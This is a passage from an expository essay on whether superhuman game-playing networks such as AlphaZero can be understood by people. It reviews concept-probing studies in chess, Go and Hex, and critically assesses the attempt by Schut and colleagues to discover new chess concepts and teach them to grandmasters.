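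A short description could still be impossible to follow. A network's policy and value depend on how it distinguishes between positions, and some of these distinctions may not correspond to any concept people have. If people can understand an explanation only when they have the concepts it uses, the true explanation of a move might mean nothing to them.

*How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* (Park, 2022) quotes an earlier paper by Egri-Nagy and Törmänen on what Go players learn from programs' recommendations. They wrote that a recommendation usually helps most when the player could have thought of the idea herself but missed an important move later in the sequence. More often, they wrote, the program chooses by a superior judgement of the whole board, which is hard to explain in human terms.

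But people may be able to learn a concept that they lack today, just as every Go player once had to learn what a ladder is. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) say they believe that AlphaZero knows things about chess that humans don't, and that people can learn from this knowledge. Four grandmasters did get better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples. This is good evidence against the claim that people cannot learn any concept unique to machines. It does not show that people can learn all of them, because the researchers first discarded any concept that they could not teach to another AI program. They therefore overstated what their method could show when they called AlphaZero's extra knowledge "ultimately not beyond human grasp" in the abstract of their 2023 preprint.

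Egri-Nagy and Törmänen warn that perhaps only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible Go-playing networks represent the game in a way that people can follow. This would be discouraging if training picked one of those networks at random, but it evidently doesn't, since McGrath and colleagues could predict many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game.

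The strongest form of the argument is that humans cannot learn some distinctions at all. One possible reason is that a distinction depends on too many conditions at once, in which case the obstacle is again size. Another is that it takes years of preparation to learn, but then it resembles advanced mathematics, which most people never learn and some do. A third reason is hard to describe, though this might only mean that people are bad at imagining concepts they could never have.

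### Olah's curve

Park's paper assumes, in a thought experiment, that AlphaGo's successors are less explainable because they are stronger. Many people probably expect this. Olah has suggested a more complicated relationship between strength and explainability. Hubinger describes it, but warns that his account is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

Olah expects the readability of models to fall, rise and then fall again as they get stronger. Very simple models are readable because anyone can interpret their coefficients. Olah thinks somewhat larger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and use confused approximations instead. As models get stronger still, their concepts become clearer and readability rises. He had found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker one. He expects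 readability to fall again around human level, as models begin to use concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien". Hubinger thinks this last fall may come only from assuming that a person interprets the model unaided. With help from AI systems, readability might level off or continue to rise.

The curve is about networks, and AlphaGo Zero's network without its search is only about as strong as a good professional. That would put it near the peak rather than on the final downward slope.

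To test the curve, researchers would need a series of networks with the same design and training method, whose strength without search ranges from well below human level to well above it. Games suit this test because Elo ratings measure strength on a continuous scale. For each network, the researchers could measure how much of its play human concepts account for. That measure alone would not distinguish alien concepts from confused ones, since both would score badly. The researchers would also need to show people examples of features that match no human concept, then test whether those people learn to recognise new examples. If Olah is right, people should find this harder with the confused features of middling networks than with the crisp features of superhuman ones.

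No such test seems to exist yet, and the closest evidence comes from image recognition. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) compares several hundred networks with recordings from a visual area of the primate brain. Similarity to the brain rose with accuracy among the less accurate networks, but declined among those near or above human accuracy. EVA-02, a superhuman network from 2023, was no closer to the brain than a small network from 2019. Olah predicted this rise and fall for the upper part of the curve. By contrast, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a robust correlation between performance and similarity to the brain across vision and language models. The two results may be compatible, because the language models whose training the second study followed were far below human level and so could only show the rise.

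Even if the fall is real, it may not be inevitable. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which more accurate networks relied less on the parts of an image that people consider important. Adding a term to the training that rewarded agreement with people made one network about 150 per cent more aligned with human judgements, by the paper's measure, and improved its accuracy by 4 per cent. So the fall may partly reflect what people train networks for.

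These studies measure similarity to brains or to human attention, and a network could differ from people in both and still be easy to explain. In chess, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that human concepts become harder to detect in a network's deeper layers, but this compares layers of one network, so it is weak evidence about whether stronger networks are more alien. Olah's curve is a reasonable guess with some support from vision research, but nobody knows yet whether it holds for Go or chess.

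### No quicker way than running it

Weinberger's point that one has to run a model to apply what it has learned suggests another obstacle, which does not depend on human vocabulary. There may be no shortcut to running the model. Some computations do have shortcuts. For example, one can add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result, instead of doing 999 additions. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, called a computation irreducible if it has no shortcut, so that finding the result by any method takes about as much work as running it.

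Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, starts with a row of white cells containing a single black one. In each new row, a cell is black if exactly one of two conditions holds: the cell above it to the left is black, or at least one of the cells directly above it and above it to the right is black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, and leaving out the white cells at either end, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle cells go 1, 1, 0, 1 and continue without any apparent pattern. Wolfram conjectures that nobody can find the colour of the millionth middle cell much faster than by working through the rows.

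The argument, as applied to Go programs, is that predicting a program's move takes about as much calculation as the program does, that no person can do that much, and that someone who can't predict a program doesn't understand it. The second claim is certainly true. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 860,000 years to reproduce the 1,600 simulations AlphaGo Zero ran to choose a single move during training.

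The first step is unproven, because nobody has shown that a Go network has no shortcut. But even a shortcut that made the calculation a thousand times faster would leave 860 years of work per move. An unaided person therefore could not in practice predict every move exactly, whether or not the computation is irreducible in Wolfram's sense. A person with a computer could do it by running the program. Filan's challenge ruled that out, though he was willing to let people use programs they had written themselves.

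The argument's last step fails because someone can know a great deal about a computation without knowing its exact result. In Rule 30, the leftmost black cell of each row always produces another one diagonally below it to the left, so we can be sure that the millionth row begins with a black cell without calculating the first 999,999 rows.

If AlphaGo Zero's search runs long enough, it will try every move to which the policy gives any probability, whatever the network's weights. When the search chooses which move to follow, an untried move gets a bonus of c · P · √N, where c is a constant, P is the probability the policy gives the move, and N is the number of simulations. This bonus grows without limit as N increases, while the average result Q of any move can never exceed 1.

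Statements about the network itself are harder to prove. For example, someone who thinks that it recognises dead groups can check many positions and find that it nearly always does, but an untested position could be an exception. Such statements can still be true or useful, but irreducibility means that one can't confirm them by working out every case.

Weinberger's own example of a falling coin supports this reply. Predicting its fall with complete accuracy would require knowing about every passing pigeon and distant star, but he accepts that the laws of gravity and air resistance, together with the coin's mass and height, will probably be enough for whatever one wants to do.

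### Understanding without equal skill

One of the people who replied to Filan asked how knowing everything a Go program knows could differ from being able to play an even game against it. If there is no difference, there is a quick argument that nobody understands these programs:

1. Anyone who knew everything the program knows could find moves as good as the program's.
2. Anyone who could find such moves could play as well as the program.
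3. Nobody can play as well as the program.
4. So nobody knows everything it knows.

Filan was inclined to accept that full understanding would allow an even game, but he noted that a program can do more computation than a person. This is a serious problem for the second step. Knowing how to multiply doesn't let anyone multiply as fast as a calculator, and someone might know everything in AlphaGo Zero's network and still be unable to apply it to thousands of positions before her clock ran out. Conversely, Thompson's endgame table allows perfect play without understanding.

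How much of the gap in strength reflects a gap in knowledge depends on where the strength comes from. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people don't have. They call the last two "superhuman knowledge" and study only those. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a fairly pure case of computing power. Its designers gave it human chess knowledge, and it became superhuman by examining far more positions than a person could, so understanding how it won requires no new concepts.

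In a passage that Park quotes, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. AlphaGo relied more on its networks, which had learned to choose which positions to examine and to judge them well. Computing power still matters, since AlphaGo Zero's network is far weaker without the search. But that gap in strength doesn't separate the contribution of knowledge from that of computing power, because a better network also makes the search more effective.

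It can be hard to tell the sources apart even for a single move. Schut and colleagues give move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only machines have, but the move probably came from the search rather than the policy. Perhaps the value network detected something in the resulting positions that no person would have, which would make move 37 an example of new knowledge. Or perhaps people would have judged those positions the same way but never thought to look at them, in which case the move would mostly be an example of computing power.

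The ratings also suggest that playing as well as a network isn't enough to understand it. Lee Sedol was probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero's network without its search, and if skill were enough, he could have explained what the network had learned.

### How far the arguments reach

The argument from size gives good reason to doubt that one person could ever fully understand a superhuman program's network, but much less reason to doubt that a group could divide the work or that one person could understand whichever part she needed. Because there is no shortcut, almost certainly nobody will predict every move unaided, but most useful kinds of understanding don't require this. The comparison with skill adds little to these two arguments because it treats fast calculation as knowledge.

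There would be reason to doubt that people could understand even part of a network if its patterns were so entangled that no part could be explained separately, or if people could not learn its most important concepts. Either could be true of a given network, but the fact that the full system beats every human player doesn't establish either one. To support Weinberger's "never", someone would have to isolate a feature that strongly affects a network's play, show it to strong players in many positions, and find that they still couldn't learn to recognise it. Even then, the players might have failed because they were taught poorly.

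## Human concepts found inside game-playing networks

A game-playing network may distinguish between positions in some of the same ways people do. McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero's chess network, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022, was one of the first attempts to check this in a superhuman program. Researchers had already found human concepts in other networks, such as units in an image classifier that respond to mountain tops or snow, but those networks had learned from pictures people took and categories people chose. AlphaZero had only the rules of chess and its own games, so any human concepts in its network could not have been copied from people.

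### How to look for a concept

To look for a concept, researchers need to score it on many positions, so McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. Chess programmers had already written many such functions. Before Stockfish had a neural network, it evaluated positions by adding up scores for material (the worth of each side's pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and other features. The researchers took 93 of these scores from Stockfish 8, a version that chess writers had already compared with AlphaZero, and wrote 116 concepts of their own. One equals 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. Another records whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if the player to move passed.

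They then drew positions from 100,000 human games, calculated every concept for each position, and recorded the network's activations at each of its 20 layers, which have 16,384 activations apiece. For each concept and layer, they fitted a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions, choosing the coefficients *w* and a constant *b* to make this quantity small:

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ Σ|w|

Here *z* is the list of activations, w·z is their weighted sum, and *c* is the concept's score for the same position. The first term is the probe's error. The second is a penalty on the size of every coefficient, with its strength set by λ. Minimizing the total usually leaves most coefficients at exactly zero. The resulting probe is called sparse because it uses only a few of the activations. A more powerful probe might predict better, but the probe itself could be computing the concept, and its success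 would then reveal little about AlphaZero.

The researchers tested each probe on 30,000 positions not used to train it. For concepts with a range of values, they measured accuracy by r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to that of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. At 0.75, the probe's typical error is half that of guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled the proportion of correct answers so that 50 per cent scores 0 and 90 per cent scores 0.8.

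They repeated all this for versions of the network saved over a million steps of training. They plotted the results for each concept on a grid of layers against training steps, which they call a what-when-where plot. Layer 0 gives the comparison with the raw board, and step 0 adds one with an untrained network. If a probe does badly on both, its later success must come from what the network learned in training.

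The probes measure how much easier each layer has made a concept to read. The network can't add any information to what is on the board, but the same information can be easier or harder to read. An encrypted photograph, for example, contains as much information as the original, but nobody can see what is in it.

### Which concepts the probes could read

Many of them, including some complicated ones, though the results were uneven.

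| Concept | How well the probes read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score for the position | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards |
| Whether the opponent's queen can be captured | High accuracy |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | High accuracy, rising throughout the network |
| Stockfish's overall score for threats | Fairly low, with a peak in an early layer and then a steep drop |
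| Imbalance (such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight) | Readable in early layers but not in the last |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as the player's bishop | Low even at its best |

For a few other concepts, accuracy stayed near zero everywhere. It was lowest for pawn concepts, and McGrath and colleagues suspect that their method was partly responsible. There are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, so a probe that can read only a few activations may miss much of the network's information about them. The same limit may have lowered accuracy for Stockfish's overall threats score, since the probes read more specific threats well. That score also depends on how serious Stockfish's programmers thought each threat was, and AlphaZero's network may weigh threats differently.

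The result for mate threats shows that the network does some look-ahead without the search, because detecting that the opponent threatens mate requires working out at least some consequences of the opponent's possible moves.

The researchers also examined the worst 0.05 per cent of predictions from the probe for Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these positions the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search continues until the exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network has to take the capture into account. The probe was apparently picking up the available capture, which Stockfish's score left out.

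For most concepts, accuracy rose quickly over the first layers and stopped rising by about layer 10. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues conclude that their concepts mainly describe the earlier layers, and that the later ones must be selecting moves or computing something that wasn't on the list. One exception is the bishop pair, which is clearest in the middle to late layers, and only very late in training, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026).

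### What AlphaZero learned first

The plots also show when each concept became readable. For many, this was around step 32,000 of a million-step training run.

To find out which concepts matter to the network's value, the researchers tried to predict the value from the concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

This time *c* is a list of concept scores, and the function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1. When the list contained only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the coefficients settled after about 128,000 steps near the values that beginners learn: three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. When the list contained broader concepts, material became important first, and king safety, mobility and threats gained much weight only from about 32,000 steps. In the preprint, material begins to count at 16,000 steps, whereas the journal version,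 which uses three training runs, reports a small effect at 2,000.

AlphaZero learned openings rapidly between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. Before then, its policy gave roughly equal probability to all 20 of White's legal first moves. Within about 10,000 steps it had fully adopted 1. e4, in which White advances the king's pawn two squares. Over the whole period, the combined probability of Black's four most popular replies to that move rose from 20 per cent, the level expected by chance, to 80 per cent. AlphaZero then spent hundreds of thousands of steps on refinements. The rapid learning began just after the network had learned what the pieces are worth, and the researchers suggest that it needed this knowledge to recognise good openings.

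Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training, with 100 games for each pairing. He thought the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in bad exchanges, which the version from 32,000 steps exploited. In his view, the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety, and by 128,000 AlphaZero was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. This is one person's reading, but it matches the order that the researchers found by predicting the network's value, and he based it on AlphaZero's play rather than its activations.

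Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. To test this, the researchers had the 64,000-step version play the 32,000-step version 1,000 times from sharp, tactical openings and 1,000 times from quiet ones. The later version was 365 rating points stronger from the sharp openings and 343 points stronger from the quiet ones, a difference too small to settle the question.

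Human players' first moves became more varied over the centuries, while AlphaZero's became less varied during training. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began with 1. e4, whereas AlphaZero started out playing every possible first move. The paper expresses variety as an equivalent number of equally likely moves, which rose from about 1.3 to 3.7 for humans and fell from 20 to about 7 for AlphaZero.

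AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies at move three, which many players today consider equally good. Of four AlphaZero networks trained from different random seeds, two gave one reply about 90 per cent of the probability, and the other two gave about as much to the alternative. But the what-when-where plots were much the same when the researchers repeated them on a second training run. The choice of reply seems to be down to chance in training, but the concepts are probably useful enough that a strong chess network will tend to learn them whatever its seed.

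### Searching without a list

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers choose to look for, so McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. At each layer, the network has 256 non-negative activations for each square of the board. The method looks for 36 patterns, called factors, that can be added together in different amounts to approximate the activations of every square. The researchers then coloured each square according to how much of a factor it contained and tried to work out what the factor represented.

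Some factors were easy to recognise. One in the first layer marked squares that a piece could reach diagonally towards the upper right, up to three squares away. The three-square limit makes sense because each layer combines information from nearby squares, so the network needs several layers to trace a bishop's moves across the board. A factor in layer 3 seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another appeared to mark good moves for the current player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

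Of the 720 factors, most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. The researchers suggest that they may have used the wrong number of factors, that the later activations may no longer correspond to squares, or that some factors may be too complex to understand without first understanding the earlier layers. They also say that even their convincing interpretations aren't definitive until someone tests them quantitatively, ideally with interventions.

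### What a probe's score leaves open

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge several limits of probing. No value of r² marks the point at which a network definitely has a concept. A successful probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept, and testing it on new positions won't reveal this if the correlation holds there too. Researchers often can't separate the two by changing the position. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for instance, moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check. Researchers can instead change the network's activations directly, but this may produce activations that no real position would cause.

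A study of Go illustrates the problem of correlates. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 10,000 games in which volunteers had commented on the moves for learners. They studied two networks, one that imitated human games and ELF OpenGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaGo Zero. They trained probes to predict, from each network's activations, whether the comment on a position would contain a particular Go term. Probes predicted simple patterns, such as walls of stones, best from the early layers, and terms from the comments best from the later ones.

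Tomlin and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a position whose comment used the word above one whose comment didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For ELF OpenGo, "pincer", a way of attacking a stone near a corner, scored 0.91, and "atari", a threat to capture, scored 0.73. But the ordinary word "opponents", included as a control, scored 0.89. ELF OpenGo presumably has no special concept for that word, which must tend to appear in comments on certain kinds of position, as the researchers also suggest. Some of the Go terms may score well for the same reason. "Fuseki", which means the opening, scored 0.84, and a probe could probably predict it just from the number of stones on the board.

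A probe can also find a concept in a network that doesn't affect its play. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, addressed this in Hex, a game in which two players fill cells on a board and each tries to build a chain between their own two edges. Beginners learn patterns such as the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can connect the stones by filling the other. The researchers probed an AlphaZero-style network for such patterns, and also built positions in which the program would win if it completed the pattern and otherwise lose. By the end of training, it could win using any of the helpful patterns they tested.

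The program passed these tests earlier in training with search than with the policy alone, so search seems to have discovered the patterns and the network to have learned them from it, as one would expect from the way AlphaZero trains. However, every test of a helpful pattern involved a chain that was about to win, so the program might have passed by responding to the imminent win rather than to the pattern. The researchers also did not check whether the network misplayed the positions in which the probe failed to find the concept.

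A low score can be misleading too, because the network may have its own version of a concept. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared Stockfish's neural network with the hand-written formula it replaced. Every concept from the formula was easier to read after the network's first hidden layer than from its input, but the probe for king safety still scored poorly. The researchers looked at positions where the network and the formula disagreed about who was clearly winning. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king at once, and the network's evaluations of such attacks were more realistic. The network had evidently learned something about king safety that a probe for the programmers' definition mostly missed.

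Their results also suggest some caution about AlphaZero's high score for Stockfish's total evaluation. In the version of the formula they studied, material accounted for more than half of the variation in the total. If the same was true of Stockfish 8, a probe could predict the total fairly well from little more than which side had the stronger pieces.

### Do human concepts fade in the deeper layers?

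*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* makes the boldest claim about how far networks depart from human concepts. Semyon Lomasov and colleagues studied a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models. It plays at about grandmaster level without search, so it is very strong but not superhuman. Its makers trained it to predict Stockfish's evaluations rather than through self-play, so any concepts it has may partly reflect Stockfish's.

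Lomasov and colleagues probed an 18-layer chess network for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The probes detected these concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in layers 2 and 5, but typically with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy by layer 15. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. They conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do and that the deeper ones become "alien".

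The researchers also used Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order. Memorised openings don't help, but ideas such as controlling the centre still apply. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, and the researchers used these to test probes they had trained on ordinary chess. For the most accurate kind of probe, accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for knight outposts and from 77.2 to 72.9 per cent for control of the centre. The abstract gives the drop as 10–20 per cent, but across all the concepts and probes in the paper's results it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

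Lomasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. That may be true, since the network also plays much worse in Chess960. But the probes, like the network, had been trained only on ordinary chess. If they relied on features that tend to accompany the concepts in ordinary positions, they would do worse in Chess960 even if the network recognised the concepts equally well there. Probes trained only on Chess960 did better than these in half of the paper's comparisons and worse in the other half, but they were trained on too few positions to settle the question.

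The fall across the layers has a similar problem, because the network may have kept a concept in a form that the probe can't read. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier case, in a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes made many mistakes about which discs were on which squares, while slightly more complex probes got the error down to 1.7 per cent. Linear probes later succeeded too, when researchers used them to predict whether each disc belonged to the player to move, instead of whether it was black or white. The information had been there in a simple form all along.

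In the chess transformer, two of the three kinds of probe read only the activations for the move the network chose. In the deeper layers, these activations may contain little besides what the network needs to evaluate that move. The third kind reads the activations for the whole position. It could in principle nearly match one of the simpler probes by using only the move's activations, but in ordinary chess it scored 12 to 17 points lower, probably because it had too few training examples. There were only 1,500 ordinary positions in total, whereas McGrath and colleagues trained the probe for each concept on at least 50,000.

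The high accuracy in the early layers may also be less impressive than it looks. One of the six concepts is the advance of the a, b and c pawns, the three on the left from White's side. The chosen move is part of the network's input, so a probe could often recognise this concept from the move alone. Lomasov and colleagues report no comparison with probes on the raw input or on an untrained network, which would have shown how much of the early accuracy came from the input.

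Other networks don't show such a general decline. In AlphaZero, the scores for threats, material and imbalance fell in the later layers, but the scores for most concepts levelled off. McGrath and colleagues thought that the network had either used those three concepts and discarded them, or stored them in a more complicated form. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that another chess network's preferences for Stockfish's concepts were erratic up to layer 5 and fairly steady from layer 6 to layer 10. This is only indirect evidence, because preferring a concept is not the same as representing it readably, but it does not suggest that human concepts stop mattering as the calculation goes on.

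Lomasov and colleagues have therefore shown that their probes stop working in the deeper layers of one network, but not that the network has replaced human concepts with alien ones. Interventions could help test whether it has. If changing the activations that represent a knight outpost in layer 5 sensibly changed the network's evaluation of the relevant moves, the concept would have contributed to the result, even if no probe could find it by layer 15.

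## Finding and teaching concepts that humans lacked

Probes can't find an idea that nobody has had, so Schut and colleagues, including several researchers from the AlphaZero probing study, used a different method to look for new ideas in AlphaZero's chess network. They then tried to teach grandmasters the ideas they found.

The researchers write M for everything the machine represents and H for everything people represent. The overlap, M∩H, includes the value of a queen. H−M contains what only people know, such as how to play against an opponent who is getting tired. The researchers hoped to find new concepts in M−H, which contains what only the machine knows.

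In a talk on the project, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) compared such concepts to the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and love that grows slowly. English speakers can learn what it means, but they have to learn a good deal about Korean culture first. In reply to an audience question, she said that M was too big for people to learn everything in it this way, and that some of it might be impossible for current human intelligence to understand.

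Chess is a good game for finding and teaching new concepts because tournaments show who the best human players are. An idea that is new to them is probably new to everyone, and a quiz can test whether they have learned it.

### Turning a choice of plan into a vector

Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations of one layer. They represent this direction with a vector *v* that has one coefficient per activation, as in a linear probe. Nobody can label positions for an unknown concept, so they used the choices AlphaZero makes in its search instead of labels.

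They ran the search from a position and recorded the line of play it preferred, along with a line it had rejected. Suppose AlphaZero preferred its line because that line had more of some quality, such as active pieces. If *v* represents that quality, the weighted sum of the activations should be higher along the preferred line. This gives the following problem:

minimise Σ|v|, subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step *t*

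Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations *t* moves into the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the corresponding list for the rejected line. Minimising the total makes the vector sparse, as in the probing study, and is meant to remove anything irrelevant to the concept. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branch off later, and left out pairs the search had rated about equally, since its choice between them may have been arbitrary.

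An invented layer with only two activations shows how this works.

| Moves into the line | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, −1) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |

If *v* is (a, b), the constraints are 4a − b ≥ 0 and 2a + b ≥ 0. Setting a = b = 0 satisfies both, and no other vector has a smaller total. The same is true in any number of dimensions, so the answer to the problem as printed is always the zero vector, which represents no concept. The researchers must have added a condition that rules it out, but neither the preprint's description of the method nor the main text of the journal article gives one.

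The usual remedy is to require a minimum gap between the two lines, such as 1. The constraints become 4a − b ≥ 1 and 2a + b ≥ 1. The vector (0.4, 0.2) satisfies them with a total of 0.6, but (0.5, 0) satisfies them with a total of 0.5, the smallest possible. The method would therefore return (0.5, 0), which gives no weight to the second activation.

A real layer has 16,384 activations, but the lines from one starting position give only a few dozen inequalities, so a huge number of vectors would satisfy them. Most of these vectors would be uninformative about any other position.

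To check that the method could find real concepts, the researchers tried it on ones that people already have. In layer 19, the last before the network splits into policy and value, the inequalities held on new positions 99 per cent of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92 per cent for themes from a set of strategy puzzles, and 76 per cent for Stockfish's concepts. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

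They also pushed the activations towards the vector for a strategic theme, and the policy then solved more puzzles on that theme. More accurate vectors helped more. This suggests that the network uses these vectors, which the earlier probing study could not show. But the themes in this test were human ones, so the result supports the method more than any particular new concept.

### Two filters

The researchers took positions from 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself. They kept only the 3,974 positions where the top move in the finished network's policy differed from that of an earlier version rated 75 points lower. AlphaZero must have learned whatever explained the difference late in training, when it was already very strong.

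To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, the activations covered 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, although the raw positions were about equally varied. They take this as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge humans lack (M−H). The evidence is weak because AlphaZero trained on its own games, so one would expect its activations to vary more on such positions. Extra directions also may not correspond to useful knowledge.

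The search produced many candidate vectors, and the researchers first discarded those they could not teach to another AI program. For each vector, they collected positions, called prototypes, whose preferred and rejected lines satisfied its inequalities. The teacher was the finished network, and the student was the latest earlier version that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. The researchers trained the student to imitate the teacher's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, the student reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

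This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers attribute this to their rule for choosing the student, so many of these concepts may have been removed because AlphaZero learned them too early, not because they were hard to teach.

As a control, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less. But the students who had studied prototypes also did better than the control students on random positions. The prototypes must therefore have taught some general chess skill as well as the concept.

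The other filter was for novelty. The researchers extracted a set of basic directions from the network's activations on human games, and another set from its activations on AlphaZero's games. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from *k* directions of each set, and measured the squared error that remained:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

Suppose again that there are only two activations and that *k* is 1. Let the human direction be (1, 0), AlphaZero's (0.6, 0.8) and the concept (0, 1). The best multiple of the human direction is zero, which leaves an error of 1. The best multiple of AlphaZero's direction is (0.48, 0.64), which leaves an error of 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors, 0.64. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1 per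 cent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 would pass both.

The novelty filter does not test whether chess players already know an idea. An idea that grandmasters understand well but rarely get to play could pass. The vectors were also already more likely to pass because they came from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty to people is partly subjective, since a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones.

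### A puzzle from one of the concepts

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster playing White chose 9.Be3, moving a bishop towards the centre, as textbooks advise. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, which puts the bishop further along the same diagonal, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. If Black does, the bishop drops back to e3, and the position is the same as after the grandmaster's move except that Black's pawn is on h6.

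Players have long known how to provoke a pawn move like this, but Schut and colleagues think what the move makes possible may be new. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which together are worth much less. White gains nothing immediately and continues developing pieces. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

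After studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever" and explained it in ordinary chess terms. The pawn on h6 makes one of Black's main plans less effective and gives White a target for a pawn attack.

Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move, and White later advances a pawn in front of his king, against the usual advice. It is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. The researchers describe the concept as using tactical threats to improve White's pieces and restrict Black's, but admit that the exact connection may not be clear.

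They also looked for statistical links between their new concepts and known ones. This concept was linked to controlling space and to recapturing pieces. However, 29 per cent of all possible links between concepts were present, so a link to space does not narrow down the concept's meaning very much. The researchers have a vector and a set of examples, but no definition that a player could use.

### What four grandmasters learned

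Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the study, which reports their results anonymously. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and had two hours to solve them at home. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines and the main alternatives for the same puzzles. Finally, they had two hours to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together.

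An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the grandmaster's notes gave the wrong reason for it.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

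The preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16, but the journal article gives it as 7 of 15.

All four improved, but the numbers are small, and nearly half of the gain came from the first grandmaster. If every puzzle were an independent trial, chance would produce a difference this large between the two totals roughly one time in 50. Without the first grandmaster's results, chance would produce the remaining difference about one time in seven.

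Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. With eight rises and two falls that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula can't give less than about 0.3. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. The gain is still suggestive. In the journal article's abstract, Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and its result a proof of concept.

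### Other explanations for the improvement

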